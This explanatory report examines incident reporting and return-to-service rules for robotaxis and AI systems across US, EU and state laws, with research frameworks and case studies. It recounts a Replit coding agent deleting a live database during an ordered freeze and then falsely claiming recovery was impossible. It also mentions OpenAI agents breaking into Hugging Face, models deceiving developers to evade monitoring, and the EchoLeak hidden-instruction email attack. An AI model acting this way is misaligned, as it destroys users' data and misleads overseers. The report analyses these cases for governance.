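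A manufacturer must describe its remedy for a defect but does not have to show that the remedy works. Part 573 requires test results only when a vehicle fails a federal safety standard, and those tests concern how the manufacturer discovered the failure. Waymo therefore met its legal duty with a July report that described no tests. Filing a report does not take a vehicle off the road either. NHTSA can investigate a remedy afterwards, as it is doing with Waymo's school bus repair, but by then the vehicles have been driving with it for months.

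### California can now restrict part of a fleet

Until April 2026, California's DMV could formally punish a robotaxi company only by suspending or revoking its permit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the DMV therefore negotiated a voluntary agreement with Cruise to halve its fleet in August 2023.

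The new rules in California DMV's *Order to Adopt* add intermediate steps. The department can restrict the number of cars, where and when they drive, and the types of road and weather they drive in, and it can require a person in the vehicle. It normally gives 30 days' notice but can act at once against an imminent hazard, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways. A company can then request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

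The DMV can also act immediately if a company has misrepresented safety information or if its driving system is under an open federal recall. The recall provision could discourage companies from filing recalls promptly, because each filing gives the DMV a reason to suspend the affected cars. That effect depends largely on how the DMV uses its discretion. In November 2026, it let Waymo's cars stay on city streets although their latest recall had no final remedy.

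To get a restriction lifted, a company submits data on how it has addressed the deficiencies that led to the restriction. The department must lift the restriction "upon satisfaction" that the company has addressed them. The rules do not specify any minimum mileage, type of test or independent check.

The requirements for entering service are much more specific than those for returning to it. An ordinary robotaxi company must first test for 50,000 miles in the conditions where it intends to operate. It must also describe its safety case, covering functional safety, the safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operations. The department may consult outside experts about the safety case. To add a new type of road to its permit, such as freeways, even a company with a clean record must test for another 25,000 miles and update the safety case. A company barred from freeways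 after a dangerous fault has no fixed mileage to complete before it returns to them.

The DMV will at least have better data for its decision. Companies must report their mileage every quarter, which lets the department calculate incident rates as well as totals. They must also keep sensor data from the 30 seconds before any collision for three years, and send the department a copy of any federal recall report on the day they file it.

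### Europe's 2, 10 and 15 days

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which include systems used in hiring, education and biometrics, and AI built into some regulated products. The act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

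The European Commission's *Article 73*, as last amended, requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which affects people in several member states. If the provider does not have all the facts, it can send an incomplete report first.

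The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, the provider must tell the authorities first. A similar rule might have saved the evidence lost on the Cambrian line. The provider does not need the authorities' permission, so the rule should not delay an urgent rollback for long.

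National authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. Under EU product law, those measures can include withdrawing or recalling a product. The authorities may have to decide before anyone knows the cause. Article 73 sets no standard that the corrected system must meet before it returns to service.

It is less clear when these requirements start to apply than what the deadlines are. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave the start date as August 2026. In July 2026, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that postponed the main obligations on high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The European Parliament's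 *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) explains that the delay allows time to prepare the necessary standards and support.

Cuatrecasas notes that the postponement covers the first three sections of the act's Chapter III. Article 73, which contains the reporting duty, is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the duty may have started in August 2026 as planned. But it applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also postponed, so the duty will probably have little effect before December 2027.

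The amendments also changed who receives some of the reports. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU's AI Office will supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and will receive serious incident reports about them. A single office could spot the same model failing in several countries more easily than separate national authorities could. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty, and the Commission published a template for those reports in 2025.

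### What American states require of AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or injury
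- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

The developer has 15 days to report an incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

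OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the published accounts mention no injuries. Of the four categories, only deception could plausibly apply. To decide whether to report the incident as deception, OpenAI would have had to judge whether the agents had deceived the company itself and whether their behaviour pointed to a much greater catastrophic risk. Both questions are hard to answer in 15 days, and the developer's own employees have to answer them.

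New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version uses California's definition instead of an earlier one based on at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the reporting deadline as 72 hours for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine for a first violation as $1 million. A developer covered by both laws will have to work to New York's deadline, because California allows 15 days for the same event.

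A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits could give outsiders some of the evidence missing from OpenAI's restart decisions. But an annual audit could easily come months after such a decision, and OpenAI resumed training 11 days after its September pause began.

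### Which near misses count

None of these laws imposes a general duty to report near misses. The federal crash order excludes them because it defines a crash as involving a physical impact. If Waymo is right that its school bus passes and closed-lane entries involved no collisions, the order did not require a report on any of them.

In May 2026, NHTSA declined to add near misses to its reporting order because of the extra burden. It estimates that the order already takes companies 19,208 hours a year. The agency relies partly on complaints and news stories to find other problems. The burden is a good reason not to collect every sudden stop, but a weaker reason to leave out a short list of dangerous events, such as driving past a school bus that is loading, because companies already have to find these events to manage their own fleets.

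A near miss can lead to a recall, because Part 573 applies to defects that create a safety risk, even if no one has been hurt. Waymo's school bus and construction-zone recalls both came about this way. But the manufacturer or NHTSA must first recognise a pattern.

California's rules cover more events that cause no harm. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see an autonomous vehicle apparently break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent. Companies must also report vehicles that stop in a traffic lane and need a person to move them. Companies still testing under a permit must also report hard braking. The DMV can ask for every incident of a particular type, with the contributing factors and the software version, so it could use one police notice to find many events that no officer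 saw.

The laws on AI models mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. Article 73 excludes near misses, although a breach of fundamental-rights obligations can count even if nobody is physically hurt. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover deception that has not yet hurt anyone, but not some other alarming events. For example, the theft of a frontier model's weights becomes a critical safety incident only when the thieves' use of the model causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that older high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for collecting them.

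### Interventions in Wuhan and Washington

One evening in March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped on the streets of Wuhan. Some stranded their passengers in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* describes one passenger who read on a screen that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out alone. Police reported no injuries and blamed a "system malfunction", which they did not explain.

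By the end of April, China had suspended new robotaxi licences, barred companies from adding cars to their fleets and called for a review, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). The freeze also covered companies whose cars had not stopped. That makes sense if regulators fear that other fleets share the weakness, but the cause they had made public was too vague for anyone to tell whether they do. The freeze does not repair the cars already in service, and Semafor reported no conditions for lifting it.

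Under California's new rules, Baidu would have had to report how long each car was stuck, whether it blocked emergency crews and whether several cars had stopped at the same time. But these reports are quarterly, so the DMV would have to request the information to get it sooner.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which govern the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced AI models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that such interventions amount to licensing in practice. A June executive order had called for voluntary government access to new models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

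In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Other developers therefore know little about what could get a model withdrawn or what evidence would get it restored. If Anthropic repaired a fault in its models during those 19 days, outsiders could have learned from the repair, but if the government was concerned about foreign access, the restoration provides little evidence about whether the models were safe.

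### Should the law define enough evidence?

Legislators have set reporting deadlines to the day or hour and varied them by type of harm, but have written almost nothing about the evidence needed to return a system to service. California comes closest to specifying that evidence, but its test is still whether the department is satisfied. The state's detailed requirements for first entering service show that regulators can specify evidence.

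Fixed criteria for return would make it harder for a company to restart a system just because it is losing money, or for a regulator to give in to pressure. Companies would also know what to measure while a system is out of service. If a rule had required Waymo to publish how many closures its repaired cars had handled correctly, outsiders could have judged whether the number was large enough.

The case for judgement is that faults differ too much for a single threshold. In October 2021, a test car belonging to Pony.ai, another robotaxi developer, hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. The Assembly's briefing traces the crash to tiny rounding differences, which the software misread as an error in the car's location. The driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Engineers could find the faulty code and test the correction directly, so tens of thousands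 of extra miles would have added little. NHTSA accepted the repair to the three affected cars. California was more cautious and required a safety driver when it later restored the company's permit.

A mileage rule could have been too weak to catch Waymo's closed-lane fault. Suppose a car meets one closed lane every 1,000 freeway miles, and its faulty software enters one closure in 50. California requires 25,000 miles before a company adds a new type of road. Over that distance, the unrepaired car would meet 25 closures and have a 60% chance of handling all of them correctly (0.98²⁵). A company could also choose quiet routes and meet even fewer closures. Once the law sets a number, regulators may find it hard to refuse a company that has reached it.

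These objections apply to a universal threshold, but not to detailed criteria for a particular case. The FAA wrote such criteria for the 737 MAX, although the aircraft's return took 20 months. A regulator restricting a robotaxi fleet could work faster by listing the situations the cars must handle, how many encounters with them it expects to see, and who will check the results. It could revise the list as engineers learned more about the cause of the incident, and would have to explain any decision to accept less than it had listed.

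## What researchers say an AI incident report should contain

A report can meet its legal deadline and still lack the information needed to find the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out the causes an investigator should consider when an AI agent does harm, and the records that would confirm or rule out each one. Public databases of AI incidents seldom hold such records because they rely on news articles and voluntary submissions.

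### Where to look for a cause

The framework draws on aviation, where investigators trace a pilot's mistake back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation. For an AI agent, the chain of causes starts with system factors, which stay the same wherever the agent runs. They include the training data and human feedback, the learning method, the system prompt, and the scaffolding (the ordinary code that connects a model to its tools). Contextual factors are specific to a particular job. Examples are a vague task, a tool that gives the agent too much access, and a web page containing an attacker's instructions.

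These factors lead to what Ezell and colleagues call cognitive errors, which are failures in the agent's processing. They use the term only for observable behaviour and do not assume that agents think like people. For example, a coding agent adding payments to a website might overlook code that already does part of the job, misunderstand what a subscription is, choose to build its own card form when a safer one exists, or forget to handle errors. A finding that "the agent misread the instruction" is incomplete in the same way as a finding of "operator error", because it leaves out the factors that led to the error.

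Testing these explanations takes three kinds of evidence. Activity logs record the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's written reasoning, and can bear on any part of the chain. The written reasoning needs careful interpretation because it does not always match the process that produced the action. System documentation and access show which version ran and what had changed recently, and let investigators rerun the system. Tool information covers what each tool allowed the agent to do and the tool's state before, during and after the incident.

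Ezell and colleagues would put only part of this in the report itself: redacted logs, the exact model and system versions, non-sensitive settings and a basic description of the tools. Developers would keep the complete logs and records of changes for investigators who ask for them.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit, whose service lets people build software by describing what they want, deleted a customer's live database. The customer, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, had spent nine days using the service to build an app. He had ordered a freeze on changes, with eleven warnings in capital letters. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,190 company profiles.

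The agent then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, which was false. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, and The Stack quoted Replit documentation describing a rollback that covered database changes.

| Part of the framework | What public sources show | What outsiders cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Training and learning method | Nothing that links the deletion to the model's training | Which model issued the command, and whether its training made that likelier |
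| System prompt and scaffolding | The agent lacked Replit's internal documentation on backups | The system prompt, and whether any code checked for destructive commands |
| Task | Lemkin repeatedly ordered a freeze | The full prompts, and whether the model still had the order in its input |
| Tools | The agent could change the single database used for both testing and live data | The exact commands and the database's state beforehand |
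| Information | Database queries came back empty | Why they came back empty |
| Observation and understanding | The agent's replies linked its actions to the empty results | How the model interpreted those results at the time |
| Decision and action | The agent ran destructive commands during the freeze | What alternatives it considered |

Much of the public explanation came from the agent's own replies. Tom's Hardware quotes one in which it said it had "panicked instead of thinking". A model generates such text after the event, and the text may have little to do with the cause. This agent had also been wrong about recovery, and it claimed to have destroyed "months of work" on a nine-day-old project. An investigator should check the agent's explanation against the logs before accepting it.

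Even without the logs, it is clear that the agent's permission to change live data was a root cause of the deletion. Replit had given the agent that permission, and the freeze was only an instruction in a conversation. SaaStr found that Replit's architecture could not enforce the freeze. Removing the permission would have prevented the deletion, whatever the model's reason for attempting it.

Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, easier restoration, and a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Replit also gave the agent access to its internal documentation. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described the separation as a beta release. The public accounts do not mention a pause in the agent's service or a test of the separation.

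According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy, which is a stronger safeguard than another instruction to the agent. When a user publishes an app, structural changes such as deleting a column can still pass from the development database to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and requires the user's approval, so the last person to check them may be unable to program. Some copied apps also shared a database with the original app, including the published versions, until Replit shut those databases down in June 2026. Development work on these apps could apparently still reach live data almost 11 months after the incident.

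Records compiled from press reports contain errors that the operator's logs could correct. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes "permanent data loss", although the data was later recovered. Accounts also differ on who recovered it. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post quoting Fast Company, credits Replit. The AI Incident Database classifies the event as unintentional and post-deployment. These labels help people find similar cases but don't explain how this one happened.

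### A template for reports and monitoring

Sidhu and colleagues propose a form that a company or member of the public would send to an outside body. That body assigns an identification number linking the first report to later ones, so a reporter need not wait for a full diagnosis. The main fields are:

| Section | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Start, detection and end dates, each marked known, estimated or unknown | None |
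| Behaviour | None | What the system did or failed to do, without causal explanations |
| System | Model name, version and intended use | Actual use, autonomy, connected tools, known safeguards |
| Impact | Who or what the incident affected, how, and the type of harm | Number of people affected, economic damage |
| Cause | Suspected technical, human and organisational factors | None |

A small but useful requirement is that reports mark unknown facts as unknown. Waymo left the cause field blank in both versions of its first construction-zone recall, so readers could not tell whether the company didn't know the cause or chose not to give it.

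The form, which covers initial and follow-up reports, has no field for the remedy, the tests of that remedy or the decision to keep the system running. It also has no field for how much the system had run, so a regulator could not calculate a failure rate from it. A final report would need to include all of this information before anyone could judge a return to service.

Good reports also depend on what a company records before an incident. Sidhu and colleagues want monitoring to be continuous, calibrated and traceable, to take account of impact, and to protect privacy by default. In practice, a company would set a target for how quickly it detects incidents, and recheck its alarm thresholds on a schedule and after major changes. It could filter repetitive alerts but would never hide severe ones. Its logs would connect each output to the model version and settings that produced it, and make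 any tampering detectable.

These aims can conflict, since a log detailed enough to reconstruct an incident often contains personal data. Sidhu and colleagues also reviewed the published safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that about half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. The companies may also have processes they have not published.

### One incident or many?

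Researchers disagree on whether an incident requires actual harm. The AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD uses "incident" only for events that caused harm and "hazard" for events that could cause it. In the Replit case, the deletion might have counted as a near miss if Lemkin had restored the database before anyone needed it, even though the fault and the repair would have been the same.

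Sidhu and colleagues also leave open whether a recurring failure is one incident or several, and how to count harm that one model causes to many people. For example, Waymo's 13 freeway entries in spring 2026 came in three clusters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o update was a single release that affected a great many conversations. Counting only the faults hides how often each one occurs, but if every occurrence is counted, one widespread fault can look like many.

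A database could count both occurrences and faults by logging each occurrence separately, then grouping those that engineers trace to the same fault. Grouping them too early would be risky, because a later failure may look the same but have a different cause. This happened in at least one of the cases where a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus after the repair.

### What cloud providers' records reveal

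Companies that run AI models on their servers have far more complete incident records than public databases do. Two studies examined such records at Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents in generative-AI services with those in other cloud services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied the systems that run language models for customers.

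| | Chen and colleagues | Ranganathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 2020 to February 2024 | April to June 2025 |
| Sample | Hundreds of thousands of incidents; a smaller, severe set for causes and fixes | 156 severe incidents |
| Method | Two researchers labelled the severe set by hand | Engineers labelled each incident by hand, then rechecked 31 |
| Causes | Infrastructure 27.2%, configuration 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, customers' usage 14.1%, operating errors 12.7% | Software that runs the model 60%, infrastructure 20%, model configuration 16%, operations 4% |
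| Detection | Monitors 61.7%, people 38.3% | Monitors 74% |
| Response | Improvised fix 22.4%, self-recovery 19.7%, rollback 15.2%, configuration fix 13.0%, infrastructure fix 12.1%, fix by customer or partner 10.0%, code fix 7.6% | No action beyond monitoring 48%, urgent code or configuration change 28%, added capacity 10%, restart 9%, rerouted traffic 4%, deleted deployment 1% |

Chen and colleagues found that people reported 38.3% of generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in the other cloud services they examined. This may be partly because the AI services were newer, since 45.9% were still in development or preview. Many of their monitors were also adapted from tools built for other services, and users were often the ones who noticed bad answers. The AI services' monitors also raised more false alarms, at 11.0% compared with 3.8% for the other services. Generative-AI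 incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate on average.

The 74% figure from 2025 covers only severe incidents in one kind of service, so it does not prove that monitoring improved. Both studies also leave out failures that nobody noticed, so monitors probably catch a smaller share of all failures than these figures suggest.

Chen and colleagues attributed 21.5% of severe incidents to code bugs, but engineers mitigated only 7.6% with a code change. The quickest way to restore a service is often to roll back a change or work around the fault, and repair the fault later. That is reasonable for an overloaded server, where a recurrence is usually obvious and does limited damage, but it would be a poor rule for an agent that can delete a customer's data.

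These records contain little about harmful model behaviour. Chen and colleagues classified 14.5% of severe incidents as invalid output, either poor-quality answers (10.7%) or faulty content filters (3.8%). All 156 incidents studied by Ranganathan and colleagues had an HTTP error code, which a server returns when a request fails. Neither flattering or dangerous advice nor Claude's poor answers would normally produce such a code. Even Replit's deletion could have looked like a series of successful requests to the company hosting the model. The small share of invalid output is therefore not evidence that harmful behaviour is rare.

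However, investigators can use the records to avoid blaming a model too quickly. Chen and colleagues found that faulty graphics processors could produce gibberish. Similarly, server faults at Anthropic put stray Thai words into English answers. An investigator should rule out such faults before looking for a cause in the model's training.

### Objections to fuller reports

An agent's logs may contain a user's emails, financial details or medical questions. Ezell and colleagues would therefore publish redacted logs and keep the full versions for a limited period, extending that period if an investigation begins or the agent does risky work. The 30-day default they cite at Anthropic may be too short, since Australian authorities learned of an OpenAI agent's activity on their Medicare portal more than two months afterwards. Some customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing,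 and Ezell and colleagues suggest restricting who qualifies for them. Sidhu and colleagues recommend replacing names with pseudonyms and combining data from many users, but they acknowledge that attackers can sometimes still recover sensitive information.

Companies may also withhold information because they do not know whether a candid report will expose them to liability. Ezell and colleagues call for clearer legal guidance but do not specify the rules, so this remedy is the least developed. Britain's rail investigators offer a possible model because they write reports to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. A law could limit how a company's report is used against it in court without excusing the conduct described. Withholding facts is also legally risky; prosecutors charged Cruise, for example, over an incomplete report.

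Ezell and colleagues suggest protecting trade secrets by having investigators examine a system at the developer's offices or through a restricted interface. METR worked at OpenAI under a version of this arrangement but could not run the main model, so on-site access alone is not enough. Secrecy also limits the Microsoft studies. Chen and colleagues withheld incident counts under company policy, so readers can compare causes but cannot calculate how often the services failed. A company could give those counts to a regulator in confidence.

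The security objection to publishing incident details is strongest while other systems still have the same weakness. In 2025, researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it, but the public notices did not explain why the assistant had followed those instructions. Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators would need the logs, the model's reasoning and the details of the patch to judge whether the fix was adequate. Publishing all of this could help other attackers, so they propose confidential reporting channels, with partial public releases or regular summaries of trends. Confidential reporting means fewer people can check the findings, and regulators may lack the expertise to do it alone.

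These objections justify withholding some details, but they don't justify every gap in the Replit record. With Lemkin's consent, Replit could publish the sequence of commands without the customer data, so that readers could see what the agent did between the empty queries and the deletion. The security risk should be small because Replit has already blocked the agent's direct access to live databases.
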